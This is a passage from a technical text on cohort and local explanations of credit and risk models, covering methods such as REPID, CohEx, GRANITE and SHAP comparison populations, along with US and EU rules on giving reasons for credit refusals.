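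Herbinger and colleagues prove that R depends only on interactions between the chosen feature and the others. If the chosen feature doesn't interact with any other, all the centred curves are the same and there is no reason to split. The share of the original R that each split removes also measures how strongly the chosen feature interacts with the feature used for the split. In a simulation where one feature's effect depended strongly on a second feature and weakly on a third, splits on the second removed 83.5% of R and splits on the third 14%.

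They also tried REPID on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Averaged over all passengers, the predicted chance of survival falls until about age 20 and then levels off. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. The prediction drops steeply from infancy to the twenties for men in the middle and lower classes, but changes little with age for women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class. These splits removed 64% of R, so a good deal of variation remains within the groups.

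GADGET, the method that Herbinger and Wright's team applied to the COMPAS risk categories, builds on REPID. According to *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), GADGET extends the tree splits from effect curves to other measures of a feature's effect. Meng and colleagues add that it can take more features into account.

Both VINE and REPID would fail on the bank with city and country customers. VINE could separate the rising curves from the flat ones, but no single split on location or housing describes either cluster. Whether REPID split on location or housing, both parts would contain the same mixture of rising and flat curves. R would not fall, so the search would stop before making the second split that would separate them. Such a perfect balance is unlikely in real data, but a search that makes one split at a time can miss a group that only two splits together would reveal.

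*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) builds a tree by starting with local explanations and gradually merging similar ones. The leaves explain single cases, the root explains the whole model, and the levels in between explain cohorts, which get larger towards the root. Users can also specify cases that they think should have similar explanations. An analyst doesn't have to settle on one number of groups and can read the tree at whatever level of detail seems useful, but still has to work out what the members of a branch have in common.

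### Recomputing attributions inside each group

CohEx groups cases by their attributions instead of their effect curves. Meng and colleagues want a set of cohort explanations to have five properties:

- **Generalizability:** the group's explanation is close to the explanations of its individual members.
- **Conciseness:** there are few groups.
- **Disjoint cohorts:** the groups occupy separate regions of the feature space, so that someone can describe them.
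- **Cohort locality:** the model's behaviour outside a group doesn't affect the group's explanation.
- **Stability:** the groups and their explanations don't change much when the method runs again or the groups change slightly.

Because of cohort locality, the attributions have to be recomputed whenever the groups change. But the groups also depend on the attributions, since members are supposed to have similar ones. CohEx therefore alternates between the two:

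1. It picks some cases at random as centres and assigns every case to the nearest centre.
2. It computes each case's attributions again, using only the members of its own group as the comparison population, and averages them over the group.
3. It looks for better groups by adding and removing centres, and prefers groups whose members have similar attributions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving, then starts again from new random centres. At the end it keeps the best result.

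Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, using SHAP values and four groups. They changed VINE and REPID to use SHAP values as well, so the results aren't for the original versions of those methods. They also included a version of CohEx that never recomputes the attributions.

| Method | Locality loss (lower is better) | Similarity of groups between runs |
|---|---|---|
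| CohEx | **0.50** | 44% |
| REPID, using SHAP | 2.53 | **100%** |
| CohEx without recomputing | 3.19 | 39% |
| VINE, using SHAP | 3.60 | 80% |

Locality loss measures how much a group's explanation changes when the model stays the same inside the group but some of its outputs elsewhere are replaced with random ones. CohEx was bound to do well on this measure because it uses only the group's members. Its loss isn't zero, probably because SHAP mixes the features of different members, and some of these mixtures fall outside the group.

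The similarity score is 100% if two runs produce the same groups and about 0% if they agree no more than random groups would. CohEx's groups vary between runs because it starts from random centres. REPID gets a perfect score because every run used the same data and its tree search has no random step. That score doesn't show whether REPID would find similar groups in new data, such as a bank's customers next month, and Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that tree-based splitting is known to be unstable.

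The results also depend on the attribution method. When Meng and colleagues used LIME on the bike data, CohEx's locality loss was 0.155 and VINE's was 0.171, so CohEx's advantage almost disappeared. The similarity between runs was below 2% for every method.

CohEx has a more serious drawback for anyone auditing a model. If it splits the original bank's customers at age 30 and recomputes the attributions, age gets zero in both groups, for the same reason as in the earlier within-group comparison. Splitting on the feature that matters has removed it from the explanation. With four groups, one for each kind of customer, every attribution would be zero, so the explanation would match each member perfectly but reveal nothing about the model.

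A search for groups with similar attributions may favour groups in which everyone gets the same prediction, because SHAP divides the difference between each prediction and the group's average prediction among the features, and in such groups that difference is zero. An analyst should therefore treat each group's description as part of the explanation, and compare the groups with each other. If age separates two groups but has an attribution of zero in both, the next step is to recompute the attributions with all customers as the comparison population.

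GRANITE also restricts the comparison population to each group, but it searches for groups where different explanation methods agree. For the bank's customer aged 30 or over with a high balance, age adds 1 to the limit when it is added first and 1.6 when it is added last, and SHAP gives 1.3. Among customers aged 30 or over, all three calculations give 0 for age and 3 for balance. GRANITE would therefore split the customers at 30, because the interaction that caused the disagreement disappears within each part. It can also look for groups where the features are nearly unrelated, so that breaking or keeping the link between them makes little difference.

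On the bike rental data, GRANITE separated working days from other days because the hour of the day has different effects on each. The researchers chose the groups on one part of the data and measured the remaining disagreement on another. For one model and one pair of methods, one level of splits left 30% of the original disagreement, two levels left 12%, and three left 4%. The researchers note that the method works best when effects change abruptly. If an effect changes gradually, GRANITE may need many groups, which are harder to interpret.

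An explanation is easier to read when different methods agree, but they can agree and still miss a feature the model relies on. At the bank, the methods agree about age within each group because they all give it zero importance.

### Keeping the feature that defines the group

*Regional Explanations*, a paper from April 2026, proposes R-LOCO, a method that can keep age in the explanation. It trains one predictor with all the features and, for each feature, another predictor without it. A feature's importance for a case is how much the error on that case rises without the feature. R-LOCO then clusters cases with similar importances and averages the importances within each cluster.

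To explain the bank's model, an analyst can treat the limits it sets as the correct answers. A predictor with both features then makes no errors. Without age, the best guess is 8.4 for a high balance and 3.6 for a low one. Without balance, it is 7 for customers of 30 or over and 2 for younger ones. The squared errors, in squared thousands of dollars, are:

| Customer | Importance of age | Importance of balance |
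|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, high balance | 2.6 | 9 |
| 30 or over, low balance | 0.2 | 9 |
| Under 30, high balance | **41.0** | 0 |
| Under 30, low balance | 2.6 | 0 |

Averaged over customers under 30, age has an importance of 21.8 and balance has zero. SHAP did not produce this result with either comparison group. Balance still scored 1.2 when customers were compared with all customers, and age scored zero when they were compared with young customers only. If an analyst asked for two clusters, the common k-means method would put young customers with high balances in their own cluster. Age lowers these customers' limits the most, and they form a more precise group than "under 30".

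R-LOCO retrains the model without age, so a proxy such as credit history can hide the bank's direct reliance on age, as in the earlier retraining example. SHAP doesn't share this weakness.

Squaring the errors also removes their sign. *Regional Explanations* gives the example of a model that outputs its first input unchanged if the second input is zero or more, and with its sign reversed if the second is negative. The two regions have opposite behaviour but identical squared errors, so the clustering cannot separate them. Adding the signed differences to the clustering data solves the problem in this example.

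The main evidence for R-LOCO comes from simulations in *Regional Explanations*, where the features that matter for each case are known. In the simplest simulation, a switch determines whether the output is the sum of inputs 1 and 2 or the sum of inputs 3 and 4. A method scores well if it ranks the two inputs in use above the others, excluding the switch. R-LOCO scored 97%, LIME 53% and SHAP 41%. When R-LOCO clustered the cases by their raw inputs instead of their feature importances, its score fell to 89%.

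The 41% seems too low for exact SHAP values. In this model, an input's SHAP value is 0.75 times the input if the model uses it for that case, and 0.25 times the input if it doesn't. Ranking the inputs by the size of these values would get about 80% right. SHAP gives some credit to inputs that have no effect on the case, as *Regional Explanations* argues, but this probably changes the ranking less often than the experiment suggests.

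In a test on real medical data, the researchers hid the features that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy fell. Clustering cases by their SHAP values and averaging within the clusters did no better than using each case's own SHAP values. Searching for groups can therefore reveal patterns without necessarily improving the explanation of a single case.

*Group Explainability Through Local Approximation* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues) describes another method, GROUX. It clusters the data into groups with a similar balance of outcomes, then fits a simple linear model to each group and uses the model's weights as the explanation. On income data, age had an importance of 0.313 in one group, 0.022 in a second and 0.058 in a third.

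Setzu and colleagues suggest that age matters most in the first group because its members are early in their careers, but their average age is 35.8, only slightly below the second group's 38.7. The average capital gain differs far more, at 4,440 against 153. In any case, these numbers describe three new models. They could help a bank that wants to replace its credit-limit model with simpler ones, but they don't show how the existing model uses age.

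### Searching combinations of protected attributes

An auditor may care mainly about groups that the law protects. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for combinations of protected attributes, such as race, sex and age, for which a feature has an unusually high or low attribution. For feature j and group C, they define the average feature importance disparity as

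D(j, C) = | (1/n(C)) Σ φ(j, x) − (1/n) Σ φ(j, x) |

The first sum runs over the members of C and the second over all n cases. The attributions φ keep their signs and can come from SHAP, LIME or another method that explains single cases. At the original bank, the average attribution for age is −4.0 among customers under 30 and 0 among all customers, so the disparity is 4.0.

The search considers groups that a weighted sum of protected attributes can define. A person belongs to the group if their sum is above zero, which allows combinations such as "young and male" and doesn't require the auditor to divide age into bands. For a given feature, the search works roughly as follows:

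1. It fits a linear regression that predicts people's attributions from their protected attributes.
2. It puts the people with high predicted attributions in the group.
3. If the group is too large or too small, it changes the cost of including each person and fits the regression again.
4. It repeats the whole search for low attributions and keeps the group with the larger disparity.

Chang and colleagues ran this search for groups of different sizes, from 1–5% of the population up to 20–25%. They prove that it finds a group close to the best possible one if a perfect solver handles the grouping step. Finding the best group can be extremely hard in general, so in practice they use the linear regression instead of a perfect solver, and the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

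They tested the method on 16 combinations of dataset, prediction task and importance measure. In about half of them, combining attributes revealed a larger disparity than any single attribute did. In the rest, the disparities were similar, and a single attribute sometimes revealed a slightly larger one because the search had stopped early.

One test used a random forest that predicts whether defendants in the COMPAS data will reoffend within two years. The average SHAP value of age was 0.012 over all defendants and 0.41 in a subgroup of about 4%. Signed SHAP values for any feature average to about zero over the comparison population, so the low overall average doesn't show that age hardly matters to the model. Dividing by an average close to zero can also make almost any group look extreme. This problem affects the ratio that Chang and colleagues report from a test with LIME, in which age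 is 225 times more important in one group than in the whole population.

The 0.41 is harder to interpret because age was one of the attributes that could define the subgroup. Suppose each extra year of age lowers a model's risk score by 0.01 for everyone. A group that is 20 years younger than average will have an average age attribution of +0.2. The search could find a large disparity by selecting the youngest people, even though the model uses age in the same way for everyone. REPID would not split these people into groups, because everyone's effect curve for age has the same shape.

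The published table lists "Asian-American" as the subgroup's defining feature. That attribute had the largest weight in the rule for membership, but a large weight can also exclude people who have the attribute. In another search on the same data, using LIME, the two strongest criteria for the age subgroup were being young and not being Asian. An auditor has to check who is in a group before describing it.

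The forest predicted reoffending for the subgroup 37 percentage points more often than for defendants in general. Its false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend for whom it had predicted reoffending, was 40 points higher. These gaps deserve investigation, but they are partly a result of the search, which selected people whose age raised their predictions. The predicted probabilities were closer to the real outcomes in the subgroup than overall.

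Chang and colleagues warn that a disparity isn't proof of bias and may partly come from a correlation between the feature and the attributes defining the group. They present the method as a way to decide where to look. In one case, previous offences had much higher attributions in a group defined largely by being male and Native American or African-American. A separate model for this group, about 9% of the training data, raised accuracy there by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. The finding might also lead someone to investigate whether policing differs for these men, since that would affect how many offences appear on their records.

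The measure can also miss groups because it averages signed effects. At the bank with city and country customers, the balance raises some limits and lowers others by equal amounts in all four combinations of location and housing. The average signed effect is therefore zero in each combination, so the disparity is zero too. A search that ignored the signs could find the difference, provided it considered location and housing together.

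### False discoveries and held-out data

A search that tries many groups will find some that look unusual by chance. Suppose a feature has a SHAP value of +1 for a random half of a bank's customers and −1 for the other half. A single group of 25 customers, chosen in advance, has a 0.4% chance of having an average at least 0.6 above or below zero. Among 1,000 separate groups of 25, there is a 98% chance that at least one will have an average that extreme.

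The average attribution for those 25 customers really is unusual, and the individual attributions can be accurate, but it is a mistake to expect the same average from the next 25 customers who fit the group's description. This is the multiple testing problem. It applies to automated searches even when the software reports only one group, because it has tested and discarded many others.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each group by dividing the acceptable overall risk of a false alarm by the number of groups tested. With 59,049 groups and an overall risk of 5%, the test for each group would need a false alarm rate below one in a million. A test that strict could easily miss a small group that the model does treat differently.

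Held-out data usually give the analyst a better chance. The bank randomly splits its customers into two parts and searches only the first. It then writes down the rule for each interesting group, such as "under 30 and renting", and applies the rule unchanged to the second part. The number of groups in the original search no longer matters, because quirks of the customers in the second part could not have influenced the choice of rules.

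The analyst still has to correct for the number of groups that reach the second part. With 20 groups and an overall risk of 5%, each confidence interval should use a multiplier of about 3.0 instead of 1.96. Without this correction, testing all 20 and reporting only the most extreme result brings back the original problem on a smaller scale.

This procedure needs a rule that can assign new customers to groups. REPID's splits provide one directly, but clustering methods need an extra step, such as assigning each new customer to the nearest centre. The customers in a cluster may also have little in common apart from their attributions.

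Chang and colleagues used held-out data throughout, normally searching 80% of the cases and measuring the disparities on the remaining 20%. For SHAP and LIME, the disparities in the two parts were very similar. They were less consistent when the researchers used the weights of a linear regression fitted to each group, because such regressions are unstable in small groups.

They also ran the search on 4,000 simulated people whose outcomes had nothing to do with their protected attributes, and the largest disparity was 0.13. When they made one feature's effect 50 times stronger for older Hispanic people, who were about 13% of the population, the largest disparity rose to 27.1. The group with that disparity included 64% of the people affected. But the feature with the largest disparity was being Hispanic, followed by age. The feature whose effect they had changed came third, with a disparity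 of 1.8.

A bank can run a similar check on its own data by shuffling the protected attributes between customers and repeating the entire search. Any disparity it finds after the shuffle is due to chance. If the disparities it found in the real data aren't much larger, they probably aren't worth pursuing.

Held-out data don't solve the problem of small groups. Holding out 20% of the 6,172 people in the COMPAS data leaves about 1,234, so a subgroup of 4% has only about 50 members in the held-out part. Chang and colleagues also used a dataset of 395 Portuguese pupils, which they divided in half. Their most extreme SHAP result there concerned school absences in a group of about 2%, or roughly four pupils, and an average over so few is weak evidence about anybody else.

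A disparity that reappears in held-out data may still come from a rule that the model applies to everyone, as in the example where each year of age lowers the score by 0.01. The analyst can check this by changing the feature by the same amount for people inside and outside the group, keeping their other inputs fixed. If the predictions change equally, the model uses the feature in the same way for everyone, and the disparity comes from the group's different feature values. If they change by different amounts, the model uses the feature differently for that group.

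## Local explanation: why the model made one production prediction

A customer who wants to know why their own limit is so low needs an explanation of that one prediction, which group averages don't provide. The original invented bank's model uses both age and balance. It gives a 25-year-old with a high balance a limit of $2,000, which is $4,000 below the average of $6,000. SHAP attributes −$5,200 to age and +$1,200 to balance.

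These numbers explain why the limit differs from the bank's average, but the customer may have a different comparison in mind, such as an older colleague with the same savings.

### One customer, four comparisons

When the comparison population is a single person, SHAP needs only four predictions. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, work through this case for the US bank Wells Fargo. Write f(a, b) for the limit of someone with age group a and balance b. If the customer has the values a and b, and the other person has a′ and b′, then

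φ(age) = ½ × { [f(a, b) − f(a′, b)] + [f(a, b′) − f(a′, b′)] }

Compared with someone of 30 or over who has a low balance, our customer gets an age contribution of ½ × [(2 − 10) + (2 − 4)] = −5. The first bracket is the effect of the age difference at the customer's balance, and the second is its effect at the other person's balance. The same calculation for balance gives +3. The two contributions add up to −2, which is the customer's limit of 2 minus the other person's limit of 4.

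| Comparison population | Average limit | Age | Balance | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 6 | −5.2 | +1.2 | Why is this limit below the bank's average? |
| 30 or over, low balance | 4 | −5 | +3 | Why do older people with less money get more? |
| 30 or over, high balance | 10 | −8 | 0 | Why do older people with as much money get more? |
| Other customers under 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Why does this limit differ from those of other young customers? (It doesn't.) |

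All four rows are correct, and the top row is the average of the other three, weighted by each group's share of the bank's customers. The +1.2 for balance comes entirely from the comparison with older people who have low balances. It doesn't mean the customer's savings raised their limit, because with a low balance their limit would still be 2.

For a complaint about age, the most useful comparison is with older people who have high balances. They have the same balance as the customer, so the whole difference of 8 is attributed to age, and the limit would change by that amount if only the customer's age changed.

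### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME fits a simple model to altered copies of one case. Its coefficients look like SHAP values but mean something different. This customer has only three possible altered copies, with a different age group, a different balance or both, and the bank's model gives them limits of 10, 2 and 4, respectively. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Suppose each change cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, so the original has a weight of 1, a copy with one change has ¼ and the copy with both has 1/16. The best-fitting linear model then has coefficients of −6.8 for being under 30 and +1.2 for having a high balance.

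The coefficients describe how the simple model's output changes near this customer. Their sum, −5.6, isn't the gap between this customer and the average or anybody else. The coefficients also depend on the weights. They would be −5 and +3 if all the copies counted equally, and would approach −8 and 0 if only the closest copies counted. An analyst using LIME therefore has to choose a neighbourhood, much as one using SHAP has to choose a comparison population. Nair and colleagues add that LIME is unsuitable for explaining a refusal if the approved applicants are so far away that one linear model can't describe both sides.

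A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For our customer, it would be "If you had been 30 or over, your limit would have been 10." Anyone with access to the model can check this by making the change. The explanation doesn't assign each feature a share of the output.

The difference matters for a 25-year-old with a low balance, who also gets 2. Compared with all customers, SHAP gives this person −2.8 for age and −1.2 for balance. They might conclude that saving more would help, but their limit would stay at 2. A counterfactual explanation would show that they have to be 30 or over to get 4, and need a high balance as well to get 10.

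Counterfactual explanations have their own difficulties. Many different changes would usually turn a refusal into an approval, and finding the smallest requires deciding how many dollars of savings count as much as a year of age. Nair and colleagues note that the line between approval and refusal is estimated from data, so a change that just crosses it may not be reliable. They also note that the search can be restricted to the features applicants can change more easily. Our two young customers can change only their balance, so a restricted search would find no way to raise their limits, though they would at least know that they can only wait.

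### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

In the United States, a lender has to give reasons when it takes "adverse action" against someone, which covers refusing credit, refusing to raise a limit, making an existing account's terms worse, and refusing to lend roughly the amount requested. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days to respond to a complete application. If the lender makes a counteroffer, such as a loan much smaller than the customer requested, it has 90 days to send a notice if the customer doesn't accept.

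The notice must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so our bank could simply write "age". (It may add that the law permits some scoring systems to use age.)

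The requirement that reasons come from scored factors also affects the choice of SHAP version. For the balance-only model described earlier, observational SHAP gave age a value of −1.2 for every customer under 30. A notice that gave age as a reason would be wrong, because the model never scores age. Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake by giving age a value of zero.

The reasons for a decision sometimes come from outside the model. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons for the refusal must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored some of the same facts.

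Under the CFPB commentary, a lender can find the principal reasons by identifying the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average can be that of people at or slightly above the passing score, or that of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either of these.

These two comparisons can disagree. Suppose an invented scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for credit history and 20 for card use:

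| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the passing score | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Card use | 20 | 45 | 50 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 25 points short on card use and 20 on credit history, so card use comes first. Compared with everybody, they are 35 points short on credit history and 30 on card use, so credit history comes first. A notice with room for both reasons would include them either way, but on a scorecard with 20 factors, the choice of comparison group can change which ones are listed.

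The CFPB had also published two circulars on these notices. The 2022 circular confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, and the 2023 circular covered the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but this didn't change the regulation, which has no exception for complex models. The 2026 rule that removed the effects test also left the duty to give reasons in place, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out.

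### Which approved applicants should a lender use?

A scorecard has separate points for each factor, so a lender can compare the factors directly. Nair and colleagues proposed the Shapley calculation for models with interactions, which don't have separate points. It divides the difference between a refused applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. They say lenders commonly use a reference with values close to the best possible, and suggest that a percentile, such as the median, would be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant.

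Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice is meant to explain why the lender refused an application and to show applicants where they fell short. A comparison with someone who passed easily could highlight gaps the applicant didn't need to close to be approved.

Even among people close to the line, there is still a choice of whom to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) tested two ways of choosing. It used simulated credit records so that each applicant's true risk of default would be known. Each of five runs had 300,000 records, with the features in six groups: revolving credit (such as credit cards), missed payments, the age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment loans and public records.

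In each run they trained a model on 100,000 records, set it to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. In one version they drew the 50 at random, and in the other they chose the 50 most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees put both people in the same final branch. They then used the Shapley formula to divide the difference in scores among the six groups of features.

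| Leading reason for refusal | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 57% | 51% |
| Revolving credit | 26% | 33% |
| Any other group | 17% | 16% |

The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants, but the totals look much the same because many of the changes cancelled out. For instance, the leading reason changed from missed payments to revolving credit for 11% of applicants and the other way for 5%.

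The choice of comparison mattered more than errors in the model. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the trained model with the true risk formula and kept the same passing applicants, the leading reason stayed the same in 93% of cases. The 32% comes from simulated applicants, so a real lender could find a larger or smaller share.

The detailed example is one refused applicant, chosen because the change was especially large. This person had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their credit limit. The attributions are in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.

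| | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any missed payments | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Attribution to missed payments | **+1.87** | +0.61 |
| Attribution to revolving credit | −0.07 | **+1.14** |
| Attribution to age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in score | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The similar applicants had all missed payments too, so missed payments explained less of the difference. But they were using much less of their revolving credit, so credit use explained more. Both lists of reasons are accurate, but they would lead the applicant to work on different problems.

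The attribution to the age of the credit file could mislead this applicant even more. When the applicant is compared with the random group, file age is the second-largest reason for refusal, although their oldest account is more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that older files meant higher risk for people who use a lot of their credit. A notice doesn't have to give the direction of an effect, so it could say only "length of credit history". The applicant would probably think their history was too short.

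The paper's main subject is a different measure, conditional weight of evidence. It measures how much a group of features changes the estimated risk of default when the rest of the record is already known:

W(j) = logit P(default | whole record) − logit P(default | record without group j)

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose that people with the same record apart from their revolving credit have a 10% risk of default, and that learning about this applicant's revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so W is ln 2.25 = 0.81.

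For the applicant in the table, W is 2.01 for missed payments and 1.05 for revolving credit. These values don't depend on which passing applicants the lender chooses. But Sudjianto and Burakov stress that the values aren't reasons for refusal, because they measure what a feature indicates about default rather than how it affected the score.

A real lender has to estimate the true probabilities. The best method in the simulation trained a second model to predict the first model's probabilities from the rest of the record. Its typical error was between 0.09 and 0.18, depending on the group of features. This error is small compared with the variation in W for missed payments (a standard deviation of 0.78), but about as large as the variation for instalment loans (0.10).

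Conditional weight of evidence also depends on the population used to estimate it. Lenders usually have repayment records only for people they accepted, who tend to look safer than applicants in general. In the simulation, estimating from accepted people alone raised refused applicants' W by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for missed payments.

Even after the lender has chosen a reference applicant, a notice based on the Shapley formula can leave out a decisive factor. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The formula divides the 4 equally, giving credit history and card use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the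 credit history or the card use would reduce the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the high card use was a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't always better. A model might apply a single penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules don't settle how to treat such combinations. A lender could reduce the risk by running both calculations and examining the cases where they produce different reasons.

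### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone provider had refused a customer a contract because of a poor score, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy when the customer asked how it had produced the score.

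The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the description must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used. It must also be concise and intelligible. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) add that trade secrecy can't completely override the right. They think the Court had in mind a local, counterfactual explanation, which shows a person what would have led to a different score.

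On that reading, our bank would have to tell the 25-year-old that someone aged 30 or over with the same balance would get 10. Telling them only that it used age and balance would not be enough, because that is true of every customer. A US notice that lists only "age" leaves out this comparison.

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. It requires member states to give consumers the right to human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. Bauer and colleagues quote a passage from the directive that includes "the main variables" in the explanation. Consumers' exact rights will depend on how each country writes the directive into its own law.

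Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses.

It is less clear when lenders have to comply with Article 86. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems in one of the postponed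 sections, so lenders and customers could disagree about whether the right already applies.

None of these European rights comes with a list of accepted comparisons like the one in the US commentary. A lender that explains a decision with SHAP values still has to choose a comparison population, and should tell the customer which one it used.

### From one odd prediction to a group

The bank may discover a wider problem when it investigates the 25-year-old's complaint. It could proceed like this:

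1. It checks the customer's record, because a mistyped date of birth could produce the same attributions in a perfectly good model.
2. It changes one feature at a time and runs the model again. With an age of 30 or over, the limit rises from 2 to 10. With a low balance, it stays at 2.
3. It makes the same changes for every other customer under 30. Being older would add 8 to the limits of those with high balances and 2 to the limits of the rest. Changing the balance makes no difference to any of them.
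4. It repeats the test on customers of 30 or over, whose limits do change with their balances.
5. It checks repayment records, where it has them, to see whether the low limits for young customers are justified.

The bank can't skip the third step, because one case doesn't show who else is affected. Suppose another model gives a limit of 2 only to people under 30 who opened their accounts this year, and otherwise treats young customers like older ones. If the 25-year-old is a new customer, both models give them 2, and both would give them 10 if they were older. But the first model disadvantages every young customer, while the second disadvantages only the new ones.

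With ten yes-or-no attributes, a customer belongs to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 59,049 groups counted earlier, because each of those 1,024 groups either requires the customer's value for an attribute or ignores that attribute. The second step narrows the search by showing which features matter for this customer, but finding the group's boundaries requires tests on other customers.

The bank can test everyone because it owns the model. An outside investigator might have to test a sample. If 50 randomly chosen young customers with high balances would all get a higher limit at an older age, the investigator can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 94% of such customers. The same result from 50 people who complained wouldn't justify that conclusion, because they aren't a random sample.

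In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) add a machine learning correction to a simple scorecard. They calculate the scorecard's share of each prediction, and treat predictions with a share below 70% as driven by machine learning and harder to explain. Counting these predictions can reveal a pattern across cases.

One such prediction would look unremarkable on its own. But in data from four East African countries, predictions for rural people fell into this category 18 percentage points more often than predictions for urban people. The gap between people with at most primary education and those with more was 32 points, while men and women hardly differed.

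The way the share is calculated may explain part of these gaps. The model predicted who had a bank account, as a stand-in for lending decisions. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the scorecard's share tends to be larger when its predicted probability is high. A group in which fewer people have accounts would then have more predictions in the harder category, even if the corrections were the same size.

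### Monitoring attributions over time

A lender may wait months to learn whether a customer repays, but it can compute attributions on the day of the decision. Production teams therefore average the attributions for each day, week or month and look for changes in the averages, often called attribution drift.

In one month after launch, a campaign for students has raised the share of our bank's customers under 30 from 20% to 40%. In another month, a data fault makes every balance arrive as low. The model is the same in both months.

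| Month | Age / balance, compared with launch customers | Age / balance, compared with that month's customers | Signed average for balance, compared with launch customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1.6 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 0 |
| Student campaign | 2.2 / 2.1 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 0 |
| Balance fault | 1.1 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0 | −2.4 |

After the student campaign, age becomes more important than balance only because more customers are under 30. The bank can confirm this by looking at the two age groups separately. Within each group, age is as important as it was for launch customers.

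The balance fault is far more serious because it cuts the limit of every older customer with a high balance from 10 to 4. Yet the mean absolute SHAP value of balance stays at 2.4 if the bank uses its launch customers as the comparison population. High and low balances have attributions of the same size in each age group, so turning every high balance into a low one changes only the sign. The signed average reveals the fault. So does using that month's customers as the comparison population, because they all have the same balance value, which makes its attribution zero.

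A team that monitors only one of these numbers can miss a fault that another would show. It should also monitor the inputs, since a count of high and low balances would have revealed this problem without any attributions.

The bank can rule out changes in its customers by explaining the same records every month against the same comparison population. Any shift in the explanations beyond the estimation error then comes from the model or the software around it.

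Some movement is chance. With 500 decisions a month and no real change, the importance of age would differ from 1.6 by more than 0.1 in about one month out of ten. With 50 decisions a month, it would stay within about 0.4 of 1.6 in 95% of months. An alert threshold should therefore depend on the number of decisions, especially when the team monitors small groups separately.

A real shift in attributions doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate or less fair. The student campaign changed the ranking without making any individual prediction better or worse. A model can also become less accurate while its attributions stay the same. If a recession made it harder for older customers to repay, the model could keep setting the same limits for the same kinds of people, with the same attributions, while losses grew. To detect this, the bank has to wait for repayment records and compare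 them with the predictions. It can then attribute the model's errors to features to find which ones have started to make the predictions worse.

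## How well explanations reveal what a model uses

A bank that uses attributions to investigate a complaint, or that monitors them, assumes that they identify the features its model relies on. Researchers can test this assumption if they already know which features a model uses. The surest way to know is to plant a misleading signal in the training data and confirm that the model has learned to use it.

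### Planted signals

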